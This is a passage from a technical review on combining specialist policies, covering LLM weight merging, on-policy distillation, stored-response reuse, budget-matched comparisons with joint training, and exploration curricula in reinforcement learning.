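| Adaptive distillation | 88.0% | 365 |
| Oracle selection for each design | 90.8% | 377 |

DARE-TIES tries to reduce conflicts between specialists by merging only some of their weight changes relative to a chosen base model. Its result depended heavily on the base. Another selective method, DELLA, reached 85.8% at best. The equal average beat both, even though the average share of each design exercised fell from about 95.8% to 94.9%, because small gains near the pass mark turned some failures into passes.

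The weight average scored 4.1 percentage points below oracle selection, and adaptive distillation scored 2.8 points below it. These gaps probably overstate how much a better merging method could gain, because the oracle picks the best specialist using the same five trials it is scored on. With three identical specialists that each pass half the time, the oracle would score 68% on average. Luck is a less likely explanation for reversals such as the one on the image filter, where one specialist passed all five trials and another passed none.

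### Choosing a teacher for each prompt

Ma and colleagues could assign teachers by domain, but the chip designs had no labels showing which specialist was best. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the specialists compete. The student started as a copy of S2, with S0 and S1 as its teachers. For each training prompt, the student wrote four testbenches and each teacher wrote two. The simulator gave a working testbench a reward of 1 plus the share of the design it exercised, and gave a broken one 0.

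If the best teacher testbench scored higher than the student's best, the teacher that wrote it scored every token of the student's responses; otherwise, the prompt was skipped. As the student improves, it matches or beats the teachers on more prompts, so distillation concentrates on the designs where a teacher still does better.

A teacher can also score highest by luck. If all three policies were equally good and no scores tied, one of the four teacher testbenches would be the best of the eight half the time. A stricter rule, which compared median scores instead of best scores, lowered the pass rate from 88.0% to 86.7%. A single excellent testbench may show that a teacher can produce a useful approach, even if it doesn't do so reliably.

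The researchers also compared three ways to handle prompts on which no teacher won:

| What the student does | Pass rate | Trials passed |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from the better teacher anyway | 86.3% | 358 |
| Learns from its own rewards | 87.5% | 363 |
| Skips the prompt | 88.0% | 365 |

Learning from a teacher that has just done no better than the student can move the student away from a good solution, so it makes sense that this option came last. But skipping and learning from rewards differ by only two trials in 415, and only five trials separate adaptive distillation from weight averaging. Each result comes from one training run, so neither gap is strong evidence. Averaging needs no training once the specialists exist, while distillation took about 25 GPU-hours (hours of work on one graphics processor). When only the first draft counted, averaging was slightly ahead, at 79.5% to 78.8%.

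Results on individual designs give clearer evidence that the student learned from its teachers. The distilled student passed the image filter every time, whereas S2 never did. Passes also rose from zero to four out of five on a colour converter, and from one to five out of five on a memory cache.

### Reusing the specialists' training history

On-policy distillation takes a lot of compute because the student must keep generating new responses. *DoubleFree* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) replaces these with responses that the specialists generated during their own reinforcement learning. The finished specialists score the stored responses once, before the student's training begins. The stored responses don't have to be good, because a low score makes the student less likely to repeat them.

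The method works only if the stored responses cover what the student would write. Let p be the student's distribution of responses to a prompt and q the distribution of the stored ones. A suitable measure is the density ratio p/q averaged over the student's responses:

R(p, q) = Σ p(y)² / q(y)

R is 1 when the distributions match and infinite if the student can produce a response that never occurs in the store. Wang and colleagues prove that, within one domain, the training update from stored responses differs from the on-policy update by at most B√(R − 1), where B limits the typical size of one response's contribution. The bound for several domains is the weighted sum of the single-domain bounds.

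A specialist's history mixes responses from many versions of its policy. If version i wrote a share αᵢ of them and has its own distribution qᵢ, then

R(p, q) ≤ R(p, qᵢ) / αᵢ

This follows because q gives every response at least αᵢ times the probability that qᵢ gives it. The history therefore covers every response that any of its versions covers. If one version covers the student's responses well and produced a tenth of the store, R for the whole store is at most ten times R for that version.

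The inequality allows mixtures to be worse than their best component, but they can also be much better. Consider a prompt with three possible responses, all equally likely under the student:

| Source of the stored responses | A | B | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.57 |
| Final specialist | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 4.57 |
| Intermediate version | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 4.57 |
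| First and final, equal shares | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 2.69 |
| All three, equal shares | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |

The intermediate version covers what the first and final versions both miss. The general bound guarantees only that R for all three is below 13.7, so it can be very loose. Wang and colleagues constructed a similar example to show that complementary coverage is possible, not that it is typical. In their measurements on Qwen3-4B, the first version soon stopped covering the student as it changed, and the final specialists covered it poorly early on. The history reduced both problems but didn't always cover the student better than the final specialists did.

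Wang and colleagues tested the method with three small language models on mathematics, programming and instruction following. The table gives average accuracy across the domains. For the specialists' row, the average uses each specialist's accuracy in its own domain.

| Policy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.6 | 48.2 | 33.5 |
| Separate specialists | 58.9 | 62.1 | 51.1 |
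| On-policy distillation | 58.0 | 61.7 | 49.9 |
| Stored responses, scored by teachers | 58.2 | 61.2 | 49.4 |
| Stored responses, imitated | 58.8 | 60.7 | 49.0 |

Every merged model scored within about two points of the specialists. Scoring stored responses cut the GPU-hours for merging on Qwen3-4B from 92 to 18. The first model's results may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the response-selection rule that had done best on the same benchmarks. Selecting responses at random gave 57.6. The figures for scored responses are averages over three student training runs, while the other merged models had one run each.

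These results also weaken the case that the student must learn from its own responses. On Qwen3-4B, imitating new responses from the finished specialists scored 57.9, almost the same as on-policy distillation at 58.0. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, imitation was clearly worse, mostly because of its results on software engineering tasks. The tasks in the later study do not require the model to act repeatedly in a changing environment, which may explain the difference. The theory bounds the error of a single update but not the accuracy at the end of training, so it does not settle the question either.

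### What language-model developers report

In 2026, it became common for language-model developers to train domain specialists and merge them by on-policy distillation. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained this way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes experts for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each expert learns from examples and then by reinforcement learning. A single student then learns from all the experts by minimising the reverse KL. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

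Xiaomi published a detailed comparison with the individual teachers in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). The figures are the company's own. On seven of the 12 benchmarks, the best teacher was a separately trained model:

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after | Difference from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | +0.2 |
| HMMT 2025, mathematics | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | +1.8 |
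| LiveCodeBench, programming | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | +0.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repair | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 |
| Tau2-Bench, tool use | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | +0.7 |
| Tau2-Bench Telecom, tool use | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | +0.3 |
| BrowseComp, web search | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | −6.3 |

The student matched or slightly exceeded most of its teachers, though differences of less than a point could be noise. The clear exception was web search, where the student gained only about a third of its teacher's advantage. This contradicts the company's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all domains. Ma and colleagues' later table for the same model omits web search because it includes only teachers trained by reinforcement learning. It adds an instruction-following benchmark on which the student scored 2.2 points below its teacher.

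On the other five benchmarks, no teacher was better than the student's starting version. Merging still raised the score on a test of difficult prompts by 4.1 points and lowered the creative writing score by 3.9. Distillation can therefore reduce an ability that no specialist was meant to change.

Developers disagree on whether a student should try to surpass its teachers. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists with the KL divergence as the only objective. Because this loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher, the developers deliberately gave up the chance of further gains from rewards. *Motif 3* (2026) also left out rewards when merging seven specialists, using only the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote. MiMo's method, by contrast, can combine the teacher's signal with ordinary rewards. Distillation can also follow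 weight averaging, as in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), which first merges the weights of five specialists for images and text, then distils from the same specialists.

Most developers choose the teacher from the prompt's domain label. Even when the labels are correct, the student may learn some domains much less well than others. In a controlled experiment with a small model, *Open-MOPD* (2026) found a large gap between the specialists and the student that varied by domain, and traced part of the problem to response length. If the loss averages over all tokens, a domain with longer responses has more influence on training. In Wang and colleagues' study, the specialists' responses averaged 5,061 tokens in mathematics, 1,820 in programming and 120 in instruction following. With equal numbers of prompts, instruction following would supply a third of the responses but only 1.7% of the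 tokens. Averaging within each response first, as Ma and colleagues do, gives every response equal weight.

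## Whether one agent with wider experience does as well

A combination of specialist policies can outperform every specialist in it and still do worse than one agent trained on all their tasks. To show that combining policies is worthwhile, a study has to compare the combination with a single agent trained on the wider data, and give both the same total number of interactions, network updates and parameters.

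### What makes the comparison fair

Four specialists that train for a million steps each use four million steps in total, so a fair comparison gives the generalist four million too. The budget should also include any runs that train or tune the gate. In the study of landing aeroplanes, 60 specialists trained for 1,000 episodes each, so a matching generalist would get 60,000 episodes, plus the episodes used to build the gate's record of past results. Generalist-specialist learning still beat a PPO generalist when its specialists' experience counted toward its total. In CHORUS, 100 more updates of reinforcement learning did not improve the student's starting model.

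Ten specialists also have ten networks, so part of their advantage may come from averaging out individual errors, which ten generalists could do too. A fair comparison would therefore pit the specialists against either a single agent with a larger network or several generalists that vote.

Choosing the best seed can make a method look better than an equally good one. If the scores of training runs are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5, the best of ten runs scores 67.7 on average. A combination that includes the best of ten specialists should therefore be compared with the best of ten generalists.

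Tuning the gate on the test cases has a similar effect, because the gate can then pick whichever specialist was lucky on each case, as oracle selection could in CHORUS. The gate therefore needs to be tuned and tested on separate cases.

### The three rooms with pooled data

In the three-room example, one agent's data was split 90%, 9% and 1% across the rooms. Suppose a second agent has the opposite bias, and each agent supplies half of a pooled dataset.

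| Room | First agent | Second agent | Pooled data | Share of the test | Density ratio, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.333 | 0.73 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.333 | 3.7 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.455 | 0.333 | 0.73 |

The largest ratio falls from 33.3 to 3.7. With the total still at 10,000 transitions, the effective sample size after reweighting rises from about 800 to 5,800.

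The largest ratio now comes from the second room, which is rare in both agents' data. It stays at 3.7 whenever the first agent supplies between 9% and 91% of the data. Only more experience from the second room can lower it, because pooling fills only the gaps that the agents don't share.

A single learner can use this pooled dataset without combining any policies. It would have 900 transitions from the second room, whereas two specialists trained separately on 5,000 transitions each would have 450 each from that room. A gate could choose between the specialists there, but neither would have learned from the other's transitions. Starting one agent's episodes equally often in each room would give even better coverage.

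### The cost of learning from other agents' data

The tandem experiments showed that better coverage does not guarantee better learning. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, holding the total amount of data equal. They trained ensembles of ten agents that shared a replay buffer. One agent acted in each episode, so each produced about a tenth of the data, but every agent learned from all of it. They compared these ensembles with a single agent that produced all its own data and had a network the size of one ensemble member's.

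The ensemble's individual members did worse than the single agent in most of 55 Atari games (five seeds) and in three of four simulated robot tasks (30 seeds). Letting the members vote, or averaging their actions in the robot tasks, often, but not always, made up for this. In most games where the voting ensemble beat the single agent, its members alone were significantly worse than that agent. Most of the benefit in these games therefore came from voting at test time rather than better exploration, and voting required ten networks.

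To find the cause, the researchers trained pairs of agents on identical batches, with one agent producing 90% of the data and the other 10%. The agent that produced 10% did much worse. The gap was about as large as the one between a single agent and an ensemble member, so learning mostly from other agents' data was enough to explain the loss. Wider coverage probably still helped, because ensemble members outperformed the agents that produced 10% of their pair's data, even though the ensemble members' data came from more policies unlike their own. Lin and colleagues left a rigorous test of this to later work.

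A larger buffer reduced the performance loss in two robot tasks, but most of the loss remained in the Atari games tested. Smaller ensembles and shared network layers improved individual members but also made them more alike, which reduced the gain from voting. Training each member to also predict the other members' values worked better. With this change and voting, the ensemble outperformed both the single agent and the ordinary ensemble.

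### Reusing data from earlier experiments

An agent can learn from a wider range of data while still generating much of it itself. In *Replay Across Experiments*, Tirumala, Lampe and colleagues (2023) stored all the data from earlier training runs and started a new agent with fresh networks. Half of each training batch came from the stored data and half from the new agent's own experience.

In tests on simulated robots, this matched or beat the alternatives, including fine-tuning a policy trained offline. It also did at least as well as periodically resetting the network without old data, so the benefit did not come from fresh networks alone. The largest gain was in a robot football task with camera images.

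Another test on robot football varied the source of the old data. The table shows final performance as a percentage of what an agent achieved after training from scratch for 400,000 episodes, by which time it had stopped improving.

| Source of old data | 10,000 old episodes, 50% new data | 100,000 old episodes, 50% new data | 10,000 old episodes, 90% new data | 100,000 old episodes, 90% new data |
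|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of an earlier run | 51% | 90% | 108% | 120% |
| Whole of an earlier run | 80% | 119% | 113% | 120% |
| Start of an earlier run | 97% | 112% | 108% | 121% |

Data from the end of training contained the best play but helped least when they made up half of each batch. Tirumala and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from a wider range of states with mixed rewards. The small set of expert episodes also did the most harm when it made up half of each batch, perhaps because the agent overfitted to it. When 90% of each batch was new data, the source of the other 10% hardly mattered.

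The comparison does not count the episodes that produced the new agent's old data, which is reasonable if the earlier experiments would have taken place anyway. Otherwise, a fair comparison would give the agent trained from scratch the same total number of episodes, although it had already stopped improving. Repeating the process gave a small further gain the second time and none the third. Old data may become invalid if the robot or its environment changes.

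### Starting episodes in neglected states

Relay evaluation showed that starting episodes from other agents' states or an agent's own past states can reduce failures. A designer can also search for starting states without any trained agent. In *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kusari (2020) used a rapidly-exploring random tree, a method from robot path planning. The method picks a random point in the space of possible states, finds the nearest state already in the tree and adds a new state in the direction of that point. Early in training, most episodes started from states in the tree. Later, more of them started near the starting state that had earned the highest reward.

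In CartPole, this raised measured coverage by 19.5% and reward per episode by 42.3% after 1,000 episodes, on average over 50 runs. Both figures call for caution. The coverage measure projects states onto a plane with t-SNE and counts the occupied squares of a grid, but each batch of episodes gets a new projection, so the same square can stand for different states at different times. The rewards appear to come from the training episodes. The method chose the starting states for those episodes, so easier starts may account for part of the gain.

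### A curriculum that grows from both ends

A curriculum is a sequence of training tasks that becomes harder as the agent improves. Pfammatter, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Voronoi-Biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of search tree to build one for tasks in which the agent earns reward only at a distant goal. Their method, BVER, trains one policy on two kinds of episode. Some begin near the final goal and aim for it. Others begin at the normal start and aim for a nearby intermediate goal. Each round has four steps:

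1. Random actions from stored states produce new candidate starts and goals.
2. The policy attempts them, and its score is the fraction of the episode it spends at the goal.
3. The method keeps mainly the states with intermediate scores and replays some that the policy has already solved.
4. It chooses where the next random actions will begin, favouring states next to large unexplored regions.

For the last step, the method draws a random point in the task space and picks the nearest stored state. Suppose the space is a line from 0 to 10 and the stored states are at 0, 1 and 2. The state at 2 is nearest to every point beyond 1.5, so the method picks it for 85% of random points. In half of the draws, the method instead takes the point from states solved in the other direction, which steers the two sets towards each other.

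The researchers gave each direction alone the full training budget and compared it with the combined method, using five seeds. The table shows the number of training rounds needed to reach a 75% success rate.

| Task | Both directions | From the start only | From the goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-shaped maze | 800 | 1,100 | not reached |
| Moving a ring between pegs | 120 | not reached | not reached |
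| Climbing a 0.7-metre box | 3,800 | not reached | 3,800 |
| Climbing down from the same box | 400 | 600 | 2,800 |

BVER also learned faster than the other methods that worked without demonstrations, reaching 95% success on a 0.4-metre box in about 65% fewer rounds than the best of them. All methods had the same number of simulation steps per round. The random actions lengthened BVER's training time by about 28%, which is small compared with the reduction in rounds. On the 0.7-metre box, methods that started episodes along a demonstrated route needed less than half as many rounds as BVER.

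The terrain test placed stairs, a row of pillars and a ramp between the start area and the goal. Each obstacle was the closest one for about a third of the starting positions. Both BVER and ordinary PPO received an extra reward for progress, since PPO would otherwise have found no solution. PPO learned only the ramp, the easiest route, and took it even when it started in front of the stairs. BVER used the stairs in 64% of its successful episodes, the pillars in 21% and the ramp in 15%.

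This result comes from one seed and 128 episodes per method. It suggests that a single policy can learn several skills that a designer might otherwise assign to separate specialists, but it doesn't show how reliably this happens. Using three routes is no advantage if the ramp always stays open, and the researchers did not block the ramp to see whether the PPO agent would fail.

Like the other methods that choose starting states, BVER needs a simulator that it can reset to any state. It also needs a measure of distance between states, and movements that are roughly reversible. A robot that falls off a box may be unable to climb back up, so the search from the top can propose starting states from which the policy cannot reach the goal. The method discards these states only after the policy has failed from them. Gravity also makes random movements more likely to take a robot off a box than onto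 one, which probably explains why the search from the ground did so badly on the tall box.

### Using several policies to collect data

A mixture that draws one policy per episode can be useful for collecting varied data. Singh, Saket and Raghuveer (2025), in *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning*, build such a mixture for tasks with many acceptable goals. Let d(s) be the mixture's discounted share of visits to goal s. The method maximises

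Z = Σ (d(s) − d(s)²/2)

where the sum runs over all goals. The first term rewards time spent at goals, and the second penalises concentrating it on a few. Suppose an agent could spend all its time at either of two goals. Visiting only one gives Z = 0.5, while dividing the time equally gives Z = 0.75, although the return is the same.

After an initial exploration phase, the algorithm repeats two steps. It first runs the current mixture, estimates d(s) from the episodes, and sets the reward to 1 − d(s) for reaching goal s and 0 for non-goal states. It then trains a new policy offline on all the data collected so far and adds it to the mixture. In the example, if the first policy visits only one goal, the reward is 0 at that goal and 1 at the other, so the next policy learns to visit the other.

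The method's guarantee depends on keeping the old data. Singh and colleagues assume that the density ratio between any mixture and the one collecting the data never exceeds a constant C. Part of their error bound grows with the square root of C, so that part would shrink to a third if C fell ninefold, as the largest ratio did in the three-room example. If the method used only fresh data, some pairs would disappear as the newest policies became less random, and C would become infinite.

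The mixture matched the best alternative's return on four simulated robot tasks, averaged over seven runs, and spread its visits widely over the goals. Each new policy learned from data that several others had collected, so the pooled data was useful to a single learner. The study does not test whether one final policy trained on all the data could replace the mixture. Training the sequence of policies takes more computation.

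### Joint and separate training of language models

Some of the closest budget-matched comparisons come from language models. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one model jointly on repairing software, operating a computer terminal and office work, and trained three specialists on one kind of task each. With the same total number of policy updates, the joint model solved more tasks than the specialists on average across three benchmarks.

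A second comparison matched computing costs:

| | Joint model | Three specialists combined |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used in training | 1.852 billion | 1.821 billion |
| GPU-hours | 12,572 | 13,091 |
| Best average success rate | 68.4% | 64.3% |

More than half of the tokens in each column come from an initial screening of the tasks, which both approaches needed. Excluding this screening, the joint model used about 4% more tokens and 6% fewer GPU-hours.

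The scoring favoured the specialists because each contributed its best result on its own task, while the joint model's three scores had to come from the same checkpoint. The specialists' 64.3% is therefore what a perfect gate would achieve if it chose among them by type of task. For both approaches, the researchers picked the best checkpoints using the benchmarks themselves, which inflates the scores somewhat, and they give no confidence interval for the difference.

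The other comparison, *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), started from the small model Qwen3-4B-Base and covered mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and tool use. Each of the five specialists trained for 400 steps and the joint model for 1,000. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks.

| Policy | GPU-hours of training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist for each domain | 15,800 | 60.2 |
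| Equal weight average | 15,800 | 53.7 |
| Best merging of weights | 15,800 | 61.0 |
| On-policy distillation | 17,200 | 61.6 |
| Joint training | 10,100 | 61.2 |

Joint training came within half a point of distillation and used 58% as many GPU-hours. When the five specialists trained for 200 steps each, to match the joint model's 1,000 in total, joint training was 4.15 points better on average. But the same number of steps can take different amounts of computing. Training for 400 steps took 6,404 GPU-hours for programming and 1,141 for science.

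Two earlier results, however, favor training specialists first. Distillation did somewhat better than joint reinforcement learning in the comparison by Ma and colleagues, and the divide-and-conquer method of Ghosh and colleagues beat a single policy trained with the same total experience. Both methods end with one policy that learns from the specialists, so the results support dividing the training more than keeping the policies separate afterward.

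### When tasks interfere

Joint training can fail when an update that improves one task harms another. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the returns on two tasks with respect to the shared parameters. A small step αg₁ changes the second return by about α(g₁ · g₂). If g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 1), the second return falls by about 0.5α. A step along their sum, α(0.5, 1), raises the first return by about 0.5α and the second by about 0.75α. But if g₂ were (−1, 0), the two gradients would cancel and no small step could improve both tasks.

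The order of updates can also matter. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues continued training their joint model on four kinds of task, with 32 task examples per update. In one run, each update used a single kind of task, rotating through the four. In the other, every update combined eight examples of each kind. The reward for office work fell to zero at step 25 with alternating updates, as the model began to misuse its tools, but stayed stable with mixed updates.

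If the steps were small and the data always fresh, one round of alternating updates would have nearly the same total effect as mixed ones. The researchers suspect delay made the difference. Their system generates responses while it trains, so an update may use responses from an older version of the model. Under alternation, three updates on other tasks could change the model before it returned to office work. Mixed updates include office work every time, which may limit that drift. Even so, the office reward had collapsed repeatedly in the earlier stage of mixed training, partly because the grading was too lenient on invalid tool use.

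Joint training can also harm tasks that it leaves out. The score on developing new software features fell from 37.9% to 28.6% after the first stage, which omitted these tasks, and rose to 39.9% when the second stage added them. The average over all five benchmarks rose from 43.6% to 54.2% and then to 60.1%, but success at software repair hardly changed.

Adding a task to the data is not enough if the agent never succeeds at it. In the initial screening, a different, faster model failed all eight attempts on 83% of the feature-development tasks. A sampling rule that concentrated on tasks with occasional successes scored 42.9%, compared with 39.8% for uniform sampling, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference, from −2.2 to 8.5 points, includes zero. Uniform sampling also led to solutions for more of the initially unsolved tasks.

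Interference was small in *To Mix or To Merge* but depended on the pair of tasks. Merging the programming specialist's weights into the mathematics specialist raised a mathematics score from 77.7 to 80.3. When the same two specialists were merged for programming, the merged model scored 60.4 on one benchmark, compared with 65.0 for the programming specialist alone. The joint model also became much worse at checking individual steps of its reasoning.

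A larger network can reduce interference when limited capacity is the cause, as it did in Shi and colleagues' three-feature task. If two tasks look identical to the agent but require different actions, neither a larger network nor a gate with the same information as the agent would help.

### When separate specialists are the only option

Sometimes the data cannot be pooled to train one agent. Two hospitals that may not exchange patient records, for example, could each train a policy and share only the policy. In other cases, the original data no longer exist and only the trained policies remain. If the environment is still available, a developer can distil those policies into a single one.

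Most methods that choose starting states need an environment that can be reset, but specialists are not always necessary without resets. Several robots working in different places can pool their records. A trained specialist can also replace a reset by taking a robot to a neglected region, where a learning agent takes over. If nobody can collect new data or share the old, the only option left is to combine the policies as they are, with a gate chosen on the available evidence.
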